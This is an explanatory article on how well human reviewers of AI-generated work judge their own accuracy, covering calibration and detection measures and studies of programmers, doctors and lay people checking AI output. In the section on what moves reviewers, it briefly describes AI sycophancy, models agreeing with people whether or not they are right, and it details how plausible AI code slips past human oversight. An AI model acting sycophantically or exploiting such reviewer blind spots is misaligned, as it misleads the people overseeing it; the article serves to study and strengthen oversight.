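# Calibration and overconfidence in human review of AI-generated work

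## What does it mean for a reviewer of AI work to be well calibrated?

A reviewer of AI work is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts they give at 80% confidence turn out to be correct. A reviewer here is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable before anyone relies on it. This could be a programmer who reads an AI agent's code and approves it for release, a radiologist who confirms or overrules a tool that reads scans, or a paid rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers, a choice the developer then uses to train the next model. Other people usually treat the reviewer's verdict as final. A well-calibrated reviewer can still miss most of the faults, so calibration is meaningful only alongside other measures.

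Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list error detection among the ways such oversight can reduce harm, but warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. In software, the check is often one person reading the code. Only 21% of the developers in the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported relying on a second developer to review agent-written code, and 38% on automated tests. Just over half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what the agents produce.

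### The human oracle

Software testers had to ask who decides what counts as correct long before AI developers did. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 for a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is simple, because it only has to check that the input *i* produces *i*². Most programs come with no such rule. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, explains that a person has to judge the output when no specification, earlier version or obvious crash settles whether it is correct. That person is a human oracle, whose verdict others treat as the truth.

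The survey also formalizes the idea. An oracle D takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Barr and colleagues compare D with a hypothetical ground-truth oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right according to G, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A reviewer falls short of soundness by approving a faulty output and of completeness by rejecting a good one.

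Most researchers in this literature tried to reduce the human oracle's work, either by cutting the number and length of the tests a person has to judge or by making each test easier to understand. Accuracy got less attention, though Afshan and colleagues generated test inputs that resembled real language and found that people judged them faster and more accurately. *A Survey on Test Oracles* calls human oracles "error-prone, slow, and very expensive", and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles in general as heuristics that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

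Calibration is meaningful only where a verdict can be wrong. Barr and colleagues allow for one case in which a human oracle cannot be wrong, which is when correctness is itself a subjective human assessment. If a rater prefers the warmer of two condolence letters, there may be nothing for the rater to be wrong about. But a reviewer can be wrong about whether a billing program handles refunds properly. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, accordingly assumes outputs whose quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can tell right away.

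A wrong verdict can do more harm in AI training than in software testing, because the model may learn to reproduce the mistake rather than a single bug getting through. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists among the method's strong assumptions that raters recognise good performance when they see it. If many raters make the same mistake, adding more raters does not average it away. AISI names some likely sources of shared error: limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users prefer fluent, agreeable, confidence-inducing outputs even when these make them less sceptical.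 For tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) denies that human approval indicates correctness.

Replacing some of the raters with AI does not remove the human oracle, because someone still has to decide whether the replacement works. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". They also object that research on when an AI should defer to a person often models the person as a "static oracle", whose competence does not change with practice or with help from the system.

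*AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, finds that human judgement shapes modern AI systems at every stage. People curate the training data, supply the preferences, audit the finished system and oversee it while it works. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision.

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: the same rater may judge the same answer differently depending on what came before it.
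- Plural and contested values: raters may disagree with no one of them being mistaken.
- Limited attention and throughput: models produce more than people can read with care.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning: a reviewer has to imagine what would happen in cases that have not come up, such as an unusual input to a program.
- Expertise-limited verification: the reviewer may not know enough to check the answer at all.

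When values are contested, the problem is mostly deciding what the right answer is. The other four directly affect whether a reviewer finds the right answer and whether they know when they haven't.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a reviewer gives N verdicts and attaches to each a probability pᵢ that the verdict is right. Let oᵢ be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Overconfidence is the simplest measure:

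Overconfidence = average of pᵢ − average of oᵢ

A negative result means underconfidence. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. Group t holds the nₜ verdicts made at confidence rₜ, of which a share aₜ were right. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated if aₜ equals rₜ in every group. In the standard example, from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US defence research agency, someone who gives statements a 0.8 probability of being true is overconfident if only 70% of them are true and underconfident if 95% are. Detecting either takes many verdicts, preferably from one person, since pooling people can hide large differences between them.

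The average gap between rₜ and aₜ, ignoring its sign and weighting each group by its size, is what machine-learning researchers call the expected calibration error. The Brier score works on single verdicts instead:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Zero means full confidence in verdicts that were all right, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of splitting the score, due to Allan Murphy, which with overall accuracy written as *a* reads:

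Brier score = a(1 − a) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − aₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(aₜ − a)²

The first term depends only on how often the reviewer is right. The second measures miscalibration. The third, called resolution, lowers the score of a reviewer whose high-confidence verdicts are right more often than their low-confidence ones.

Resolution is closely related to discrimination, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* computes as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. A common alternative is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. A person can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. In an example from *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a participant who believes they got 75% of a set of face-name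 pairs right, and did, counts as calibrated. They could meet that standard without knowing which pairs they got wrong. Conversely, *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* points out that an underconfident person may still be very good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Discrimination is more useful than calibration for deciding which verdicts to recheck, and it is harder to fix. If a reviewer's confidence is always ten points too high, subtracting ten points from every rating corrects it. But no such adjustment can help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones if the reviewer was equally confident in both.

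### Measuring detection

Confidence measures treat all verdicts alike, whereas the purpose of review is to stop faulty outputs. Two rates describe that directly:

Catch rate = faulty outputs rejected ÷ all faulty outputs

False-alarm rate = good outputs rejected ÷ all good outputs

Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people can perceive from how readily they report it, turns the pair into two more telling quantities. Imagine that each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread. The decision criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer stops approving and starts rejecting.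 If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width, then:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. A criterion of 0 is midway between the two averages. A positive criterion means the reviewer is lenient and rejects work only when their suspicion is above that midpoint by some margin.

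Signal detection methods can also be applied to confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are affected by response biases, such as a general tendency to give high ratings, and review signal-detection measures as an alternative. One of these, meta-d′, measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the verdicts, while a ratio below 1 means that they reflect only some of it.

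### One hundred outputs

Take a reviewer who judges 100 outputs, 10 of them faulty, and states 95% confidence in every verdict.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Faulty outputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The reviewer was right 88 + 3 = 91 times out of 100 while reporting 95% confidence, so overconfidence is only 4 points. The Brier score is (91 × 0.05² + 9 × 0.95²) ÷ 100, or about 0.084. In Murphy's decomposition, 0.0819 of that comes from the errors themselves and 0.0016 from miscalibration. This is a good reviewer by the usual standards for judging confidence.

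The catch rate is 30%. Review lowers the share of faulty outputs by about a quarter, from 10% beforehand to 7.4% (7 of 95) among those approved.

The averages look healthy because good outputs outnumber faulty ones nine to one. On the good outputs, the reviewer was right 98% of the time and slightly underconfident. On the faulty ones, the reviewer was right 30% of the time at 95% confidence, a gap of 65 points. Weighted nine to one, the two gaps average to 4 points of overconfidence. It would be unfair to demand calibration on the faulty outputs alone, since the reviewer doesn't know which ones they are. For the same reason, a calibration score shouldn't be read as a measure of protection against faulty work. Someone who approves all 100 outputs unread, at 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, with 90% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.09, but catches none of the 10 faulty ones.

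Discrimination in the example is zero because the reviewer's confidence never varies. Suppose the same reviewer gave the same verdicts but marked 20 of them at 60% confidence and the other 80 at 99%, and that 8 of the 9 mistakes fell among the 20. Accuracy and catch rate would not change, but the Brier score would drop to about 0.058, and a colleague who rechecked only the 20 less confident verdicts would see 8 of the 9 mistakes.

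In real data too, pooling questions can make confidence scores look better calibrated than they are. Shi and colleagues rescaled AI models' confidence ratings to fit the models' actual accuracy across several sets of test questions. Calibration error fell for all the questions together but stayed at 0.14 to 0.18 within the separate sets. They also note that better-calibrated probabilities do not necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

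Signal detection theory helps explain why the reviewer catches only 30% of the faults. The false-alarm rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 1.3. This means the reviewer can tell faulty work from good work fairly well but is very reluctant to reject anything. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 faults but wrongly reject about 21 good outputs, and accuracy would fall to 77%. Each extra fault caught would mean sending back about four more good outputs, which is worthwhile if the faults are missed haemorrhages but not if they are clumsy sentences. When faults are rare, lenient reviewing gives higher accuracy, and reviewers also tend to become more lenient.

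Ten faults are also very few to judge a reviewer by. If a reviewer catches 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Many studies of review plant only a handful of faults per person, so their figures for individual reviewers are less reliable than their averages.

### Confidence, trust and the sense of having checked

Questionnaires about AI review tend to conflate three states of mind: confidence in the verdict (that this code meets the requirements, for example), trust that the AI tool usually gets things right, and the sense of having checked thoroughly. Someone who approves everything without reading it might report the first two but, if honest, not the third.

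In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants use a coding agent to write Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and, separately, how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Thoroughness averaged 4.14 when they had caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed it, while confidence hardly differed. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. The thoroughness ratings were useful only for comparing a participant's own tasks, because participants who rated themselves higher overall did not check more than the others. Dissanayake and colleagues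 therefore distinguish perceived oversight (the ratings), behavioural oversight (reading the code, running one's own tests) and effective oversight (whether the participant found and fixed the defect).

Reviewers' trust in an AI tool can affect how confident they are in their evaluation of its output. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while more experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. The crossover was at roughly four years of experience. Respondents with more confidence in the tool also tended to have more confidence in their own evaluation of the code. When a reviewer reports being 90% sure, that figure may therefore reflect what they found in the output or only the tool's reputation.

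### What can move a reviewer

A low catch rate can come from poor sensitivity or a lenient criterion. Urging reviewers to be stricter changes their criterion but doesn't help those who cannot see the fault. Five influences recur in research on review, and each could affect sensitivity, criterion or confidence differently.

Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list it among the distortions that contaminate the feedback used to train AI systems. If seeing the AI's answer first makes both good and bad outputs look a little more reasonable, the effect is the same as using a more lenient criterion. If it also keeps reviewers from working out their own answer, their sensitivity also falls.

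Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It probably reduces sensitivity most, because a reviewer who gathers no evidence has no basis for telling a faulty output from a good one. The reviewer may remain just as confident, since trust in the tool can take the place of evidence.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they believe or want to hear whether or not it is right, most clearly affects confidence. A reviewer who asks the AI about a doubtful verdict and hears agreement may keep the verdict and feel surer of it. Accuracy then stays the same while overconfidence grows. If the model agrees with wrong verdicts as readily as with right ones, its agreement does not improve discrimination.

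Fatigue is the decline in attention and effort as work goes on. A tired reviewer may take in less of each output, which lowers sensitivity, or may approve doubtful cases to avoid writing an explanation for rejecting them, which moves the criterion. The catch rate falls either way, so only the false-alarm rate can distinguish the two. It also falls if the reviewer has become more lenient, but holds steady or rises if they have become less able to tell good work from bad.

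Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of unaided practice. It lowers a reviewer's sensitivity over months or years, too slowly to notice from one review to the next. Reviewers who still rate their judgement by what it was when they wrote the code themselves will gradually become overconfident, even if their habits stay the same.

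## How well does a reviewer's confidence predict whether the review is right?

In most experiments so far, a reviewer's confidence only weakly predicts whether the review is right. Programmers who miss a hidden defect in AI-written code are almost as confident as those who find it. People who can consult an AI that gives wrong answers are much surer of their own answers than people who work without AI. In the clearest contrary result, untrained adults tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, though they were still overconfident overall.

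Most of these researchers recorded confidence on a rating scale, such as 1 to 5. Ratings are enough to measure discrimination but not calibration, because a participant who answers "4 out of 5" could mean a 70% chance of being right or a 90% chance.

### Programmers who missed hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the coding agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. Participants could submit their code only after it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. The visible failures did not pass, and a comment explained what was wrong.

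Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). They handed in 34 of the 43 solutions with missed defects at a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had caught the defect. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 after a catch and 4.12 after a miss, and in the second round, 4.22 and 3.94. Differences this small would not help a colleague decide which solutions to recheck.

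Confidence also varied little between tasks, although participants caught the easiest defect nine times as often as the hardest.

| Task | What the silent defect did | Caught | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
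| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Billing had both the highest catch rate and the highest confidence, so the ratings had some relation to performance. But participants were least confident on Tags, where they caught half the defects. On Conflicts, where 11 of 12 missed the defect, they were about as confident as usual.

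Time on task distinguished catches from misses better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of this gap is probably because participants who spotted the defect then had to correct the code and run it again. A minimum review time would not have solved the problem, since participants spent longer than average on Conflicts and almost all of them missed the defect, while Billing took the least time.

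Participants' sense of having been unusually thorough also predicted whether they caught the defect better than their confidence did, although the correlation was only about 0.27. Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for signs of good review in participants' behaviour and physiology. Participants who caught the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, against 43% for those who missed it, which could reflect reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs.

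Participants had some reason to feel confident, because they went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But they looked into a risk that followed from the task's requirements in only 40, and their check produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35. In Billing, rerunning the supplied example revealed nothing, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then have been zero. A reviewer who runs several irrelevant tests that all pass has learned nothing about the defect but may well feel surer that the code is right.

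### Good work is easier to judge than bad

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, also found that reviewers were about as confident when wrong as when right, in a task that involved no repairs. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition, here one about a function's result, is false. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale of 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

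One function returned the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion looked plausible but raised an error if a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it.

These participants caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones. In signal detection theory, that corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, meaning that they could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting assertions.

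Time was again more informative than confidence. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Nobody had to fix anything, so repairs cannot explain the difference, but suspicion could explain part of it. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. These programmers thought an assertion was wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of them they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm a doubt they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements and were wrong in seven of those.

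An earlier experiment suggests that the tendency to approve does not depend on trust in an AI tool. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can validate formal specifications, rules for a system's behaviour written in precise logic. Engineers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim for one family of logics, and none had tested it on people other than the authors.

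One study tested 62 participants on a game of capture the flag played on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules guarantee a win, that no plan can satisfy them, or that some plans satisfy them and still lose. Participants were right 45% of the time. Since half of the rule sets in the pool guaranteed a win, someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

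Participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all possible plans. Confidence was less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher on right answers than on wrong ones. These problems occurred even though participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer and the best performer won another $25.

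Both experiments used roughly equal numbers of good and bad items. Faults are probably rarer in everyday review, so a reviewer with the same bias would have less reason to notice it.

### Confidence that comes from the AI's answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how much an AI's answer can raise confidence when the answer is wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, and the researchers had picked questions that this AI almost always got wrong.

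The researchers measured confidence only in the third experiment, which they call Study 2. Without AI, participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and answered 28% of the questions correctly. With AI available, their average confidence was 75.9 and they answered 10% correctly. If the scale is read as a percentage chance of being right, participants were overconfident by about 2 points without AI and 66 points with it.

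Participants who believed that AI systems get most film questions right could sensibly have been 76% sure of the AI's answer, and over a normal mix of questions that confidence might be about right. The experiments therefore show poor discrimination, meaning that people did not notice when the AI failed, more than they show that people trust AI too much in general. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how people would behave in this task if the AI were usually correct. But participants with AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

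Participants also said "I don't know" less often when they had AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. This matters for review because a reviewer who admits to being unsure can pass the work to someone else. However, participants were asked to answer questions, not to judge whether the AI's answer was correct. People whose job is to find faults might be more suspicious.

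Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. Study 3 reminded them of this rule at every question. Study 4 did the same but showed the AI's answer whether or not participants wanted it.

| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
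|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having something at stake made people with AI more accurate and, in the last two experiments, somewhat more willing to decline to answer. In Study 3, it also led them to ask the AI for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Access to AI did not weaken the effect of stakes on declining, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

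Even with this improvement, participants answered far too often. Under this payment rule, people should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. In Study 3, participants with AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined 8%, so they got about 76% wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent. Stakes also had little effect on how sure people felt. In Study 2, confidence with AI was 73.5 when money was at stake and 75.9 when it was not.

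Shaw and Nave (2026) call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave ran experiments in which they secretly varied whether the AI was accurate. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

In an early study of this kind, *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. This task is closer to review than answering film questions is. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the overestimate may well have changed.

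*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people believed they could check an answer. The researchers surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included the same four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to maximising profit under several constraints. Participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

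In the last survey, 93.8% thought their solution to the hardest problem was correct and 80.0% said they could prove it. Only 11 of the 23 participants (47.8%) had the right answer. A summary table in the paper gives 13.0% for the same result, which is inconsistent with 11 of 23.

These percentages describe different groups, because the accuracy figure also includes people who had not used ChatGPT. In a sample this small, 93.8% must mean 15 people out of 16. Even if all 11 correct answers came from those 16, at least four of the 15 who believed they were right were wrong. The gap between belief and accuracy among ChatGPT users was therefore at least 25 percentage points, though it may have been much smaller than the 46-point difference between the raw figures.

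Participants were less confident in their general abilities than in the answer in front of them. Only 59.1% said they could check solutions to complex problems, and most of them rated this problem as complex. Asking people about their verification skill in general might therefore miss the overconfidence they show once they have a plausible solution to look at. Hümmer and colleagues did not test whether participants could verify solutions, so the 80.0% can only be compared with how often participants had the right answer.

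### Where confidence does track accuracy

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, report much more informative confidence ratings. They asked 136 adults without forensic training to judge photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each participant saw ten real and ten AI-generated images, answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" for each, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain).

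Accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 to 82% at a confidence of 7. A court or an insurer could use ratings like these to decide which judgements to send to an expert. None of the studies of code found a comparable rise.

Good discrimination did not make these participants well calibrated. Tan and colleagues converted each confidence rating *c* into a probability of being right:

p = 0.5 + (c − 1)/12

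A rating of 1 counts as 50% confidence and a rating of 7 as 100%. The average rating was 5.18, or about 85% confidence, while overall accuracy was 64.8%, so participants were overconfident by about 20 percentage points. They were wrong 18% of the time even when they were completely certain.

The confidence ratings also added only a modest amount of information to the verdicts, less than the steep rise suggests. If we ranked images by how synthetic they looked to participants, using verdicts alone, a synthetic image would rank above a real one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Tan and colleagues found that the figure was 69% for verdicts and confidence together.

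Four AI models judged the same images, and their confidence predicted their accuracy less well than the human participants' confidence did. GPT-5.1, for instance, was right 65% of the time when its confidence was 5 and 29% of the time when it was 7. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The task differs from most review of AI work because participants had to decide whether an AI had made an image, not whether the image was faulty. They also knew that some of the images were AI-generated, whereas a reviewer often has no particular reason to expect a fault.

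### Visible cues and fluent explanations

The most plausible difference between the photographs and the code is that many of the photographs contained visible clues. Participants identified 93.0% of the images from the easiest of six image generators but only 48.5% of those from the hardest, no better than chance. A distorted label or an impossible shadow gives the viewer the right answer and a reason to be sure of it, so confidence and accuracy rise together. A reviewer who only glances at the code and sees the checks pass gets no such clue to a silent defect. If easy images account for most of the link between confidence and accuracy, confidence should be a much poorer guide to accuracy among images from the best generators.

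Visible clues could also explain why slower judgements were more accurate for code but less accurate for photographs. In the image study, the fastest fifth of answers (median about 12 seconds) were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the slowest fifth (median about two minutes). Participants could not zoom in, so if nothing looked wrong at first, looking longer gave them little new evidence, whereas a programmer can use the extra time to run a test that settles the question.

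Participants in the image study also misread clues. They called 51.3% of the real receipts synthetic, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on printed receipts.

A visible failure may make reviewers more careful, but only until the agent gets something right. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

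The samples are too small to establish this. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. If every task is treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 29% to 71% for the 24 tasks and almost zero to 41% for the 11. The study's overall catch rates also imply one more catch after a visible failure than these two groups contain. If that catch belonged to the smaller group, it would double the group's rate. Reviewers caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of all those that came after it.

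Fluent explanations can raise confidence without adding anything a reviewer can use. Kaufman and Murali showed participants some assertions with plain-English comments describing what they checked. Accurate comments did not significantly improve participants' judgements. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none. That difference in accuracy might be due to chance, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones.

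Siu and colleagues presented the rules of the game as logical formulas, as a decision tree or in English. Participants preferred the English version and tended to find it easier, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. A reviewer who finds an explanation easy to follow may assume they have understood the work it describes.

### Expertise

In some of these studies, skilled reviewers catch more faults, but their confidence does not clearly predict their accuracy better than less skilled reviewers' confidence does. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginner programmers caught 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are unreliable. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience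 with AI agents had no detectable relationship with catching defects, which suggests that programming skill helped but familiarity with delegating did not.

Kaufman and Murali, by contrast, found that programming experience, knowledge of Python and practice in writing assertions did not predict accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Participants who worked with the coding agent had to think of an unusual case and build a test for it, which is a large part of what programmers learn on the job. Judging an assertion is closer to solving a short logic puzzle, and many working programmers seldom write assertions.

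People who knew formal methods did somewhat better at validating specifications, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. They were also very confident, but not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Participants without this background were slightly more confident when they were right. The familiar group had only 13 people, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that an expert's certainty deserves more weight than a novice's just because the expert is right more often. The most informative confidence ratings in any of these studies came from untrained adults judging photographs.

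### Feedback and practice

Repetition alone seems to do little to improve accuracy or calibration. Participants in the image study were right on 63.2% of their first five images and 64.2% of their last five. In the surveys by Hümmer and colleagues, the share of ChatGPT users who thought they had solved the hardest problem rose from 63.6% to 93.8% over the six months, while accuracy among all participants went from 50.0% to 47.8%. The share of participants who used AI daily also rose, from 52.4% to 95.7%. The surveys were small and the mix of participants changed each time, so the rise in confidence may not mean that any individual became more confident.

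After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants feedback by showing them the results for their first three solutions. The catch rate for silent defects then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35), while average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Any narrowing of the gap between confidence and performance therefore came from better performance.

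Practice may explain much of the improvement, since by the second round participants knew how the software worked and what kind of task to expect. When their checks exposed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They went beyond the compulsory checks about equally often in both rounds, in about 92% of these tasks in the first and 91% in the second.

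Participants may also have learned from their results that code can pass every check and still be wrong. One who had felt good about all three tasks but failed one said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Each participant saw the correct, silently faulty and visibly faulty solutions in the same order in both rounds, so an attentive participant could also have guessed which task hid a defect. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that completed both rounds without seeing results.

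Participants stayed as confident as before in the second round, but they still missed almost half of the silent defects, and when they did, their confidence averaged 3.94 out of 5. Staying confident was not necessarily irrational, because someone who checks more carefully after learning that they missed a defect has grounds to feel just as sure of the next solution.

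## What does seeing the AI's answer first do to a reviewer's judgement?

Reviewers who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to end up close to it, even when it is wrong. Some of this is sensible, because a good adviser's answer deserves some weight. But in an experiment with intensive-care doctors, bad recommendations swayed the doctors about as much as good ones. In another experiment, few statistical analysts mentioned the AI when explaining their choices. The best-known remedy, making reviewers judge first, looked promising in an influential early experiment but did not help in a recent one with doctors and medical students.

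### Two explanations of anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

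Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. If anything from 20% to 50% seems plausible, someone who starts at 10% will stop near 20%, and someone who starts at 65% will stop near 50%.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. Asking yourself whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, and they are still the easiest to recall when you make your own estimate. In one of their experiments, people compared the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate with a high or a low figure. That figure affected later estimates of the gate's height more than estimates of its width. Selective recall explains this difference more easily than adjustment from a number does, because the number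 was the same in both cases, but thoughts about the gate's height are little help in judging its width.

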